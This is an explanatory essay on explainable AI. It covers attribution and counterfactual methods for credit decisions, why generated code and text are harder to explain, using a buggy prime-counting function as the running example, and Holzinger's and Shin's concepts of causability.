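# Explaining generative AI: what users of generated text, code and images need to understand, and how causability judges it

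## What explaining an AI system has usually meant

Explainable AI is the part of computer science that tries to show people why an AI system produced a particular output. The problem is about as old as AI itself. Holzinger, Langs and colleagues (2019), in *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine*, point to early expert systems such as MYCIN, a program for identifying the bacteria behind severe infections. MYCIN worked on symbols that people could read, and it could print a trace of its steps. With machine learning, programs began to tune their own numbers on past data instead of following rules written by people, and the reasons for an output became much harder to find. Most of today's explanation methods date from after that change, and researchers designed most of them for decision systems, meaning AI systems that return a label, score, ranking or recommendation.

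The usual example is a refused loan. An applicant fills in fixed fields on a form, such as income, existing debt and number of credit cards. The bank's model turns these into a score, which the bank compares with a threshold to decide yes or no. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) lists three things an explanation might do for the applicant: help them understand the decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a yes next time. The same explanation may not do all three. An applicant whose file contains another person's debt needs to spot the error, while one whose file is correct needs to know what to work on.

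The law often requires lenders to give applicants some explanation. *Comment for 1002.9*, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of its rules on credit notices, says a lender must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal, and these must be factors the lender actually considered or scored. The bureau thinks more than four reasons are unlikely to help. It also lets a lender name a factor, such as "length of residence", without explaining how it affected the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a ruling about an Austrian who failed an automated credit check for a phone contract of €10 a month. The Court held that the customer must be able to understand which personal data were used in the decision and how. Explaining how different data would have changed the result could be a suitable way to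 do this, but handing over the algorithm is not enough.

### Readable models and explanations made afterwards

A bank can make its credit decisions easier to explain by choosing a model that people can read, such as a short decision tree or a scorecard that adds points for income and subtracts them for debt. Holzinger and colleagues call such systems ante-hoc, or interpretable by design. The bank in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a credit model that is harder to explain because it combines several hundred decision trees. This model needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has made its prediction.

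Computer scientists often describe a trade-off in which more readable models are less accurate. Holzinger and colleagues broadly accept this, though they also cite medical work in which readable models were about as accurate as the best opaque ones. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) say that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs checking. Their example is attention, the mechanism by which a language model gives some words more weight than others. Some researchers had treated attention weights as a built-in explanation, but later experiments cast doubt on that.

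Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation accounts for one output, such as the decision to refuse this applicant. A global explanation describes how the model treats applicants in general, which an auditor looking for discrimination would want. A field can matter little across the bank's customers and still determine the outcome of a single application.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built a rough global picture of a model by selecting a representative set of local explanations. They also showed that a single local explanation can reveal a flaw that the model's accuracy does not. Their text classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism, and it was right on 94% of posts it had not trained on. But the explanation for one post showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing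 to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them in the atheism group.

### Attribution

Ribeiro and colleagues found those words with LIME, a method of attribution, which gives each part of the input a share in producing the output. For the loan, LIME would make many altered copies of the application, run each through the bank's model and record the scores. It would then fit a simple formula to those scores, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the real application. The explanation is the formula's own weights, one for each of a few fields. LIME uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any model. But the formula holds only near this one application, much as a straight line can follow a curve for a short stretch. If the model's scores change sharply even between near-identical applications, no simple formula will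 fit well. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how well the formula fits and showing the user that estimate.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP starts from the model's average output, as if nothing were known about the applicant. It then reveals the fields one at a time and measures how much each one moves the score. The order can matter, so SHAP averages each field's effect over every possible order, and that average is the field's share. The shares add up exactly to the difference between the average score and this applicant's score. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among attributions that work by adding up shares, only this division meets three conditions: the shares add up in this way, a missing field gets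 nothing, and a field's share never falls when the model changes to rely on it more.

When the model is a weighted sum and the fields are independent of one another, a field's share is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. In an invented example, a bank starts every applicant at 330 points, adds 4 points per £1,000 of income, subtracts 5 points per £1,000 of debt and adds 10 points per credit card. It lends to applicants who score 450 points or more.

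| Field | Average applicant | This applicant | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £40,000 | £30,000 | 4 × (30 − 40) = −40 |
| Existing debt | £8,000 | £14,000 | −5 × (14 − 8) = −30 |
| Credit cards | 2 | 4 | 10 × (4 − 2) = +20 |
| Total | 470 points | 420 points | −50 |

Low income did the most damage, debt came next, and the extra cards helped.

Real models are rarely this simple, because fields interact. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives a made-up example. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when both are present. Missed payments add 3 on their own, and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Whichever of the two paired factors comes first in the order adds nothing and the other adds 4, so averaging gives each of them 2. A refusal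 letter with room for two reasons would therefore name the missed payments and the enquiries. Yet correcting either of the paired factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter. If the credit-use entry were a clerical error, the applicant would have no reason to check it. The averages are calculated correctly, but they divide up responsibility for the score, which is a different task from telling the applicant what to fix.

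### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation shows what to fix by naming a small change to the input that would have changed the result. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a bank refused an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted them with £45,000. The invented applicant above was 30 points short, and either an income of £37,500 or debts of £8,000 would have been enough.

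Wachter and colleagues look for the "closest possible world" in which the applicant succeeds, but it is hard to decide what counts as close. Whether £7,500 more income is a bigger change than £6,000 less debt depends on the person, so they often prefer to offer several counterfactuals instead of the single nearest one. They also stress that the bank can provide counterfactuals without revealing how its model works internally.

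A counterfactual describes how the model behaves, which may not match how the world works. It can be true that this bank would have approved the loan at an income of £37,500 even if the extra income makes no one likelier to repay. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists two further limits: a counterfactual can show people how to game the system, and it may not reflect what happens inside the model.

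### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose the bank in the invented example writes to the applicant that having four credit cards counted against the application, when the cards actually added 20 points. Most people would believe the bank, because having many cards sounds like a bad sign. An applicant who therefore cancels two of them drops from 420 points to 400 and is further from getting a loan.

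The letter is plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process that led to the output. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. The CFPB requires lenders to give the true reason for a refusal even when the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. Its example is "age of automobile", which an applicant could easily read as a mistake.

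Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind, because people act on it. They say nobody can judge faithfulness by reading the explanation, since anyone who already understood the model would not need one. Somebody has to test the explanation against the model's behaviour, and the result may depend on the test. One common test keeps only the factors that the explanation names and checks whether the output stays the same. Another removes those factors and checks whether the output changes. For example, a bank might refuse anyone with a recent default or a bankruptcy, and an applicant might have both. A letter that names only the default passes the first test, because the default is enough for a refusal. It fails the second, because the bank would still refuse the applicant over the bankruptcy. Shanklin and colleagues prove that tests like these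 can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that whoever picks a test has to justify it by what the explanation is for. Jacovi and Goldberg would stop classing explanations as either faithful or unfaithful and ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its use.

Even a faithful and convincing explanation may give this particular applicant little understanding of cause and effect. Holzinger and colleagues treat that understanding as a separate quality, which they call causability.

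### How generative systems produce text and images

A generative system produces new text, code, images, sound or video instead of a decision. The thing it produces, such as a function, an essay or a picture, is called an artefact.

Language models write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Suppose a letter so far reads "Your application has been", and the model gives "declined" 60%, "refused" 30% and everything else the remaining 10% (invented figures again). About six in ten letters will continue with "declined". Because each token affects the probabilities of those after it, one early draw can change the rest of the text, and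 the same prompt can give different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the software takes the most likely token each time.

The probabilities come from training. Schneider (2024) describes up to three phases of it in *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)*. The model first trains on an enormous amount of text, typically by predicting the next word. It then trains on examples of instructions with good responses, and finally on data that reflects human preferences, such as people's rankings of its answers.

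Many image generators use a different method, called diffusion. During training, a program repeatedly adds a little random noise to real pictures until only noise is left, and the model learns to undo this. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes some at each step until an image appears. This alone could produce a convincing picture, but the user couldn't choose what it showed. The system therefore also converts the user's prompt into numbers, which steer the process towards a picture that fits the words. As with text, the result depends partly on chance, because different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt.

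### Explaining a generative system, or explaining with one

People use phrases like "generative AI and explainability" for two different tasks. One is explaining what a generative system produces, for example by working out which words of a prompt led to a particular line of code. The other is using a generative system to explain something else, usually a decision system.

Papers on explaining AI often use refused loans as an example. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) describes a scenario in which a chat system receives the SHAP values behind a refusal and tells the applicant that a credit score of 580 "contributed -0.35 to the decision". That explanation is faithful, but an ordinary applicant probably couldn't do much with it. The applicant then asks about having a higher income, which calls for a counterfactual.

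Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested how well language models turn SHAP values into written explanations. They took 100 unfavourable decisions from each of four datasets on credit, employment and education. Five language models received each person's details and the three fields with the largest SHAP values, and wrote a letter explaining the decision. The researchers then checked whether each letter correctly described a field as having helped or hurt the person. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 98.6% of the time and GPT-4o mini 71.2%. In 86% of the errors, the letter presented something that had helped the person as a reason for the bad outcome. Van den Bulck and colleagues call the general pattern a "plausible falsehood". In the German credit data, having no checking account counted in the applicant's favour, but GPT-4o mini never described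 this, or two similarly counterintuitive effects, correctly.

Chance can explain little of this, because the researchers had set the temperature to zero. They suspect that the weaker models' assumptions about what should matter override the SHAP values. In the employment data, one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini presented it as counting against the employee in 37 of 39 cases, on the reasoning that longer experience goes with stability and commitment. Such a letter depends on two systems, and the SHAP values explain only the prediction, not why the language model turned a strength into a weakness. A company that wants to correct its letters has to explain the language model too.

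## Why a generated artefact is harder to explain than a decision

A programmer asks an AI coding tool for a function that reads a user's input and counts the prime numbers. The tool returns this Python code:

```python
def count_primes():
    """Read the user's input and count the primes."""
    n = int(input("Number: "))
    total = 0
    for d in range(2, n):
        if n % d == 0:
            total += 1
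    if total == 0:
        print("Prime")
    else:
        print("Not prime")
```

The code is tidy, and it is named and described as a function that counts primes. But its loop divides the number that the user typed by each smaller whole number from 2 upwards, and `total` records how many of these divide it exactly, so the function only tests whether that one number is prime. For an input of 10, it prints "Not prime" instead of 4, the number of primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7). In *Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design*, Sun, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) showed software engineers a function with the same fault, written by the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, in workshops on what users of such tools want to know.

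To explain the refused loan, SHAP divided a single score among a fixed set of fields, and the counterfactual showed what would change the result from no to yes. Neither method is easy to apply to the generated function, because the programmer's request has no fields, the function has no score, and it isn't obvious what would count as a different result.

### Size

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, as much as the toss of a fair coin. Now take a text of 200 tokens, roughly twice the length of the function above, from a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Each token is one choice out of 50,000, which is worth up to log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, so the whole text can carry up to

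200 × 15.6 ≈ 3,100 bits.

Schneider estimates that a generated artefact generally contains thousands to millions of bits, while a classifier's output contains a few dozen at most.

The 3,100 bits are a ceiling. A text would reach it only if every token were equally likely at every step, and then it would be gibberish. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, estimated how many plausible next tokens a model effectively chooses from. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, had about 1.3 on science and mathematics exam questions. Another open model had about 2.2 when it wrote stories. At those rates, 200 tokens carry about 70 bits in an exam answer and 220 in a story. Both are far below the ceiling, but even 70 bits are enough to distinguish more than a billion trillion texts.

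Yang and colleagues also found that the number of plausible choices usually falls as the text gets longer. This makes explanation a little easier, because a few early tokens may determine much of what follows. In the prime function, the important choice is whether to loop over possible divisors of one number or over all the numbers up to it. Once the code starts looping over divisors, printing "Prime" or "Not prime" is the natural way to finish.

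### Several questions about one output

The programmer could ask why the function doesn't count, why it prints its answer instead of returning it, or why it tries every divisor up to n − 1 when it could stop at the square root. The answers may have little to do with each other. Perhaps the printing comes from the word "user" in the request, and the slow loop from beginners' tutorials in the training data. The engineers in Sun and colleagues' workshops likewise meant several things by the quality of code, including correctness, running time, memory use and how easy the code is to understand and test.

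A refused loan has one obvious alternative, an approved loan, but the question "Why did I get this function?" is incomplete until the programmer says what they expected instead. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, point out that counterfactual methods generally assume an output with a single dimension, and often just a few possible values. Text fits neither assumption. Comparing texts word by word doesn't help, because renaming `total` to `found` changes the text without changing the program. In one experiment in *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the same coding prompt 50 times at temperature zero and produced six distinct versions. They differed in details such as variable names, spacing and comment wording, which hardly anyone would want explained.

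Goethals and colleagues get around this by adding a second program, a classifier, that checks the output for one property. In their case studies the property was political leaning, toxicity or sentiment. For the prime function it could be whether an input of 10 gives 4. The result is again a yes or a no, and somebody can look for changes to the prompt that flip it. But the explanation covers only the property somebody thought to check, and a programmer who trusts the function's name has no reason to check its output for 10.

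Often there is also no single right answer to compare the output with. Many different programs count primes correctly. The request could mean the primes up to the number typed or the primes in a list that the user types in, and this ambiguity may partly explain a disappointing function. With a poem or a logo, people can disagree about whether anything went wrong. Schneider adds that when outputs are hard to score, so are explanations of them, because researchers have no agreed answers to test them against.

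### Chance

A language model draws its tokens one at a time, so the probability of a whole output is a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Here x is the prompt, y is the output, and y₁, y₂ and so on are its tokens. Each factor depends on the prompt and on all the tokens drawn so far. A credit model gives the same applicant the same score every time, but this formula gives only the probability of each output. Goethals and colleagues note that someone looking for a counterfactual, a change to the prompt that would change the result, may get a different result by running the same prompt again.

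A user who asks "Why did I get this?" may therefore want to know why this kind of output was likely, which depends on the model and the prompt, or why the software produced this particular output, which also depends on chance.

In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) show how to change a prompt or an earlier word while keeping the randomness in text generation fixed. Their software draws a random number for every possible token, adds it to the logarithm of that token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total. If it stores the state of its random number generator, it can reuse the same random numbers after the change. In their example, a model generates an answer giving its favourite colour as blue, the colour of the sea, and they change "blue" to "purple". With fresh random numbers, the model then generates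 a thank-you to the user for asking, but with the original ones it generates a description of purple as the colour of lavender, which has the same structure as the first answer.

The same method can separate the two questions about the prime function. To keep the sums short, suppose that a single token determines whether the function tests one number or counts primes. The probabilities and random numbers in this table are invented.

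| Prompt | Choice | Probability | Logarithm + random number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Test one number | 60% | −0.51 + 0.30 = −0.21 |
| Original | Count primes | 40% | −0.92 + 0.50 = −0.42 |
| Reworded | Test one number | 45% | −0.80 + 0.30 = −0.50 |
| Reworded | Count primes | 55% | −0.60 + 0.50 = −0.10 |

Testing one number has the higher total with the original prompt, but counting has the higher total when the prompt is reworded and the random numbers stay the same. The rewording would therefore have fixed this particular function. But it raises the chance of a counting function only from 40% to 55%, so a programmer who relies on it next time still has a 45% chance of not getting one.

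Few users could get an explanation like this today. The provider would need to store the state of the random number generator, or someone with access to the model's probabilities would need to infer the random numbers from the text, as *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) does. Chatzi and colleagues point out that two sampling methods can produce exactly the same probabilities but give different answers about what would have happened under a different prompt, so the answer depends partly on how engineers built the sampler.

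Setting the temperature to zero often fails to remove chance, although in theory it should. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a test in which one model was asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The cause was how busy the server was. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. That changes the rounding slightly, which can tip a close choice between two tokens. The reason for a particular word may therefore be how many other people were using the service at that moment. When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size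 no longer mattered, all 1,000 texts were identical, although generation was slower.

### One output or the whole range

Kumarage and Saarela observed in *Explainability in Generative AI* (2025) that LIME and SHAP assume a given input always leads to the same output. In a later review, *Explainable Generative AI* (2026), they conclude that an explanation of a generative system should show how the model's probabilities, internal representations and sampling together produce "families of plausible outputs", rather than justify a single output. They would judge such an explanation by how much it reveals of the mechanism, how well its users understand it and how accurate it is, and they warn that improving one of these often worsens another.

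For a programmer who has to write the next prompt, it is more useful to know that 60% of the functions will test a single number than to know which random numbers came up. The programmer can estimate that percentage by running the prompt ten times. If eight of the ten functions test a single number, the prompt probably needs rewriting. If only one does, the original result was probably bad luck.

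But their definition leaves out people dealing with one particular output. If a company puts the prime function into a product and a customer loses money, the customer will ask about that function, not the others the model might have written. The replay method of Chatzi and colleagues shows that a causal account of one output is possible, at least for someone with access to the sampler. How much the distinction matters also depends on the task. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 wrote test cases for the same requirements in three separate runs and succeeded about 96% of the time in each. When runs agree this closely, an explanation of one output will often suffice for the others.

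### Prompts in place of forms

The bank designs the application form, every applicant fills in the same fields, and an applicant may need years to earn another £7,500. The programmer writes the request from scratch and can rewrite it within seconds, so advice on what to change in it is easy to follow and test.

Words are harder to treat as fields, however. SHAP could compare the applicant's income with the average income, but there is no average word to replace "count". Goethals and colleagues list several options, such as deleting the word, masking it with underscores or replacing it with a synonym, and the explanation can depend on the choice. Word order also affects meaning, unlike the order of fields on a form.

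Some changes to a prompt also affect the output for no reason a person would recognise. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which changing a prompt's format but not its meaning moved accuracy by a median of 7.5 percentage points across the tasks tested. The smallest change that fixes the prime function might be an extra line break. That would be a faithful counterfactual, but the programmer would learn nothing from it about how to write prompts.

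The input also grows during a conversation. If the programmer replies "No, count them", the model's next attempt depends on the original request, the correction and the faulty function it wrote. Schneider argues that an explanation may then have to cover the whole exchange, including how the person and the system influenced each other.

### Tools, files and other companies

Suppose the coding tool is an agent that works in steps and can read the project's files, search the web and run code. It reads an old note in one of those files about adding a prime test, and writes the function above. Scoring each word of the programmer's request with an attribution method would not explain the mistake, because the mistake came from the note.

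In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested attribution methods on two sets of agent tasks, one of them about airline customer service. SHAP and LIME could show which kinds of behaviour were associated with success across many runs, but they couldn't reliably show what had gone wrong in one failed run. A language model did better by checking the full record of each run against a list of possible faults. One of these faults, losing track of the state of the task, was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that explanations of agents need to cover the whole sequence of actions and the information that came back at each step.

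Several companies may also have contributed to the function. Schneider describes a supply chain in which some firms provide data, one trains the model, another adapts it to a task, and the user steers it with prompts. A bank can be expected to answer for its own credit model, but the company that sells the coding tool may not know what code the model behind it learned from.

One advantage of extra components is that people can inspect what passes between them. Ehsan and Riedl (2024) make this point in *Explainable AI Reloaded* about systems that search the web before answering. Nobody can usefully read the model's billions of numbers, but anyone with access can see which documents the search returned. In the example, a list of the files the agent had read would lead the programmer straight to the old note.

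### What Schneider asks of an explanation

Schneider argues that generative AI makes explanations both more necessary and harder to give. People now adjust outputs to their own wishes and have to check them for errors. The systems also reach far more people, including schoolchildren and people in distress, and developers can't foresee every use. Accuracy scores are of little use for open-ended tasks, and misuse and lawsuits raise the question of who is responsible. Explanations are harder to give because the systems are more complex, their users are more varied, and the companies behind the most popular models keep them closed. A model that explains itself can also make things up in the explanation.

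Not all of this is new, since banks keep their credit models secret too. A generated function is harder to explain than a loan refusal mostly because the output is larger, the user goes back and forth with the system, and the result needs checking. Schneider's list of what explanations should offer includes a requirement each for interaction, checking and the supply chain.

Verifiability means that an explanation should help the user check the output. A programmer can check "The loop counts the divisors of the number you typed" against three lines of code, while "This uses a standard method for finding primes" sounds reassuring but doesn't help them check anything. Schneider warns that when users can't check an explanation, a wrong one may lead them to reject a good output or accept a bad one. The effort of checking also matters, since few people will spend an hour checking a function they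 could have written in ten minutes.

Lineage is a record of who supplied the data and model behind an output, and which data or processes led to it. For the prime function, it might include the model version and the files the agent read. A court would want this record in a dispute over copied code, and so would the programmer trying to find the old note.

Interactivity lets users choose what to have explained. A few reasons can explain a refused loan reasonably well, but a picture has too many details to cover in one explanation, so users need to be able to ask about one part and then another. This works only if they know what to ask. Schneider also suggests having the system choose what to explain, such as whatever is most surprising about the output. That would suit the prime function better, because the programmer needs to be told that the function never counts anything before they think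 to ask about it. Cost and security, which Schneider also lists, mostly concern the companies that would have to provide the explanations.

### Is generation only a chain of classifications?

One could argue that explaining a generated artefact doesn't require new methods. At each step the model chooses one token out of perhaps 50,000, which is a classification with many classes. On this view, existing methods could explain each choice, and adding up the results would explain the artefact.

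The probability p(y | x) is a product of one factor per token, so its logarithm is a sum of one term per token. That sum is a single number, which SHAP can divide among the words of the prompt. The probability of a given text stays the same even though the sampled output varies. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) describes software that applies LIME and SHAP in this way to a target text fixed by the user. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) averages the log-probabilities of the tokens instead of summing them. If a provider reveals only text and no probabilities, its method measures how similar each new output is to the original.

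But a single number for the whole text can hide what the programmer wants to know. Suppose that deleting "count" from the request lowers the logarithm for the function's name by 3.0, because `count_primes` becomes an odd name, and raises the logarithm for the loop by 2.8, because a loop that tests one number now fits the request better. The total falls by only 0.2, so "count" appears hardly to matter, even though it strongly affects both parts. The function is wrong because its name and loop conflict. Scoring them separately would reveal this, but somebody has to know to split the text there.

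An explanation of a single token may only point to other tokens the model wrote. For example, a model might write a function that checks whether a number is prime and ends by printing "Prime" or "Not prime". The model wrote those last lines mainly because of the loop it had already written above them. An explanation that points to the loop is correct, but the programmer still doesn't know where the loop came from.

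Some evidence also suggests that a model's choice of word can depend on words it hasn't written yet. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) studied 23 open models with questions whose answer was a noun such as "elephant". They altered the model's internal activity at the question mark to push it towards a different noun. This changed the answer and affected whether the model wrote "a" or "an" before it. An explanation of "an" based only on the preceding words would leave out the influence of the noun that follows.

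Researchers disagree about how common such planning is. Maar and colleagues found it in models of every size they tried. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could read information about a coming rhyme in three families of models, but when they swapped parts of the models' internal activity, only one model depended on that information. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* reports that even large models seldom plan far ahead. Pushing a model towards a word shows that it can use such a plan, but it may not normally write that way. Maar and colleagues also have some evidence from ordinary writing. When they removed the last word of a rhyming couplet's second line and hid the first line, the models still restored a word with the right rhyme more often than chance.

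The case against the objection doesn't depend on planning. The old methods can explain any number extracted from an artefact, but they don't show which number answers the user's question. Some generators also don't build their output in a chain. Image generators work on the whole picture at every step, and the language models in *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) fill in several missing tokens at once.

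### Can checking replace explaining?

An applicant can't test a model's decision to refuse them, but a programmer can run a generated function, enter 10, and see within seconds that the result isn't a number. If people can check the output, it may not matter much how the model produced it, just as they rely on pocket calculators without knowing how they work.

This argument works for the prime function, as long as the programmer picks the right test. The function correctly prints "Prime" for 7, but it also prints "Prime" for 1, which isn't a prime number. A compiler, which translates code for the machine, wouldn't detect this error. *PROBE* (2026) found that compiler feedback helped language models repair simple faults such as missing imports, but that the models still often mishandled unusual inputs.

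More thorough checks take more skill. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) examined generated C++ programs with tools that catch errors while a program runs and with a formal verifier, which looks for possible violations of a rule. It examined three separate answers to each task because the same prompt can give programs with different structures. A clean result for one answer doesn't mean the next would also pass.

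Text can be harder to check than code. Ehsan and Riedl asked ChatGPT to summarise a paper they had written. The summary listed the wrong authors, which they noticed at once, and included made-up but plausible publication details. It also described the paper's framework as having three dimensions instead of two, an error that one of the paper's own authors almost missed. Today's models probably make fewer such mistakes. But people usually ask for a summary because they haven't read the original, and checking every claim would mean reading it.

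Checking can replace explaining when the artefact is small, its purpose is clear, and the user can recognise a good result or has reliable tests. For example, checking is enough for an experienced programmer who has a good set of tests for a prime counter, or for someone choosing a picture for a party invitation. It is not enough for a student with a summary of a paper they haven't read, a patient with medical advice, or a manager with a 10,000-line program that nobody on the team has read.

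Even when a check finds the fault, it may not show what to do about it. The programmer who sees "Not prime" still has to decide whether to reword the request, run it again or look for an old note in the project's files. Running the function also wouldn't reveal that its code came from someone else's copyrighted work. A beginner who can't follow the loop may not understand what the failed test means, and would need someone to explain that the function tests one number and never counts primes.

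## What causability asks of an explanation

Suppose the coding tool prints an explanation under the prime function. The programmer reads it and finds it clear, but still wrongly expects an input of 10 to give 4. Nobody could detect this failure by inspecting the tool, because the mistake is in what the programmer believes. Holzinger and colleagues coined the term causability for how well an explanation helps its user understand. They work on medicine, where a pathologist has to decide whether to act on a program's analysis of a tissue sample.

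### Holzinger's definition

They define causability as how far an explanation of a statement helps a human expert reach a given level of causal understanding for a particular use, judged by its effectiveness, its efficiency and the user's satisfaction. Anyone measuring it must first specify the expert, the context and the level of understanding. For the prime function, these could be a working programmer, the decision whether to keep the code, and the ability to predict what the function prints for any whole number.

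The three criteria come from usability research. Effectiveness means that the explanation describes the statement in adequate detail, and efficiency means that it does so with as little time and effort as possible. Satisfaction is how satisfactory the user finds the explanation for making the decision. A line-by-line commentary on the function might be effective but slow to read. "This tests one number and never counts" takes a few seconds to read and is enough for someone who knows what a prime test looks like.

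Causability is supposed to measure the quality of explanations, just as usability measures the quality of use. The comparison is imperfect because people who have misunderstood an explanation often don't know it, and may be just as satisfied as people who have understood. Someone who tries to print a document with a badly designed program, by contrast, soon finds out whether it worked.

Holzinger and colleagues also say that explainability is a property of a system and causability a property of a person. By explainability they mean that a method highlights the parts of the data or model that contributed to a prediction, without reference to how any person thinks about the subject. A heat map over a tissue image does this whether or not anyone looks at it. But they define causability as a grade for an explanation, and that grade also depends on the reader and the task. A sentence about divisors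 may satisfy an engineer and baffle a schoolchild. It seems more accurate to call causability a relation between an explanation, a reader and a use.

The definition deliberately mentions only experts. Holzinger and colleagues distinguish the explanations that doctors give each other from those that teachers give students and those that scientists derive from laws, and say they mean the first kind. Many people who use a coding tool are not experts in what they ask it for. A student who requests a prime counter because they can't write one needs something closer to teaching. Applying the definition to such users means lowering the required level of understanding or accepting a much longer explanation.

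### A causal model, or a mapping onto one

When people explain their own judgements, they already refer to a human model of causes. Holzinger and colleagues asked an experienced pathologist to explain a diagnosis of alcoholic steatohepatitis, a fatty and inflamed liver caused by drinking. The pathologist listed about a dozen observations, including fat in roughly 30% of the tissue, swollen liver cells and slight scarring. A colleague can follow the list because both have learned how this disease damages a liver and how that damage looks under a microscope.

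Most machine-learning models contain no such account of causes. They have learned which patterns in the pixels go with which diagnoses. Holzinger and colleagues therefore say that the causability of a machine's explanation can be measured only if the explanation rests on a causal model or someone defines a mapping between the machine's workings and the human's model.

Holzinger (2021), in *Explainable AI and Multi-Modal Causability in Medicine*, compares this mapping to finding similar areas on two completely different maps. For example, researchers at a cancer centre in Toronto trained a network on 840,000 small images of tissue, and some of the features it learned correlated with structures that pathologists already recognised. This gives a pathologist a familiar starting point, although a correlation does not explain causes. Holzinger adds that a mapping is necessary but not sufficient,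 because understanding also depends on what the reader already knows and expects.

For high-stakes decisions, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommends using only models that people can read, which would avoid the problem. Holzinger replies that medicine would then have to give up its best-performing models. This objection is even stronger for generated code, because no short decision tree can write a program on request.

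What the programmer wants explained determines whether an explanation of the prime function can meet the mapping condition. The code itself is a causal mechanism whose steps correspond to ideas a programmer already has, such as divisor and remainder, so two sentences can explain what the function does.

Explaining why the tool wrote this function is much harder. It requires mapping the billions of numbers in a language model to a phrase like "treated the request as a question about one number", and the model may have no part that corresponds to that phrase. A tool can easily print such a sentence even though nobody has established the mapping. The sentence sounds like an account of causes because it uses the words a person would use about their own thinking.

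Holzinger and colleagues want ways to measure understanding at each of three levels of causal question, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Association, written P(y | x), concerns what someone should believe about y after seeing x. Intervention, P(y | do(x), z), concerns what happens to y if someone sets x, given circumstances z. A counterfactual, P(yₓ | x′, y′), concerns what y would have been under x, given that x′ and y′ actually happened.

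| Level | Question in medicine | Question about the prime function |
|---|---|---|
| Association | What does this feature of the tissue suggest about the disease? | Does a loop over divisors suggest that the function tests a single number? |
| Intervention | Will this treatment cure the patient? | Will a request with "how many" in it produce a function that counts? |
| Counterfactual | Was it the treatment that cured the patient? | Would this function have counted if the request had said "how many"? |

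A programmer can answer the association question quickly by reading the code. The intervention question matters most for the next attempt, and the programmer can answer it by running the new prompt several times. The counterfactual question is the hardest because it concerns this particular function, so answering it requires the random numbers that the sampler used.

### Shin's version

Shin (2021), in *The effects of explainability and causability on perception, trust, and acceptance*, moved causability from hospitals to news recommendation and defined it as the extent to which users can understand the explanations they get. Shin treats it as an antecedent of explainability, even though users can't understand an explanation before receiving it. The reason is that causability determines how much each property of an explanation matters, and therefore what a system should explain and how. For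 example, the exactness of similarity scores hardly matters if readers of a news app can't understand them.

Shin found that explanations of why the system had recommended certain articles generated trust, while causability gave users "emotional confidence". *Why Does Explainability Matter in News Analytic Systems?* (Shin, 2021) reports experiments in which adding understandable explanations to recommended news also raised trust. In those experiments, the explanations themselves gave readers emotional assurance, so the two papers give slightly different sources for the feeling.

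Both papers are about recommended news, so applying them to generative tools is an inference. A poor recommendation wastes a few minutes of the reader's time, and readers can usually tell whether an article was worth recommending by reading it. The prime function, however, can go into a product before anyone notices the fault.

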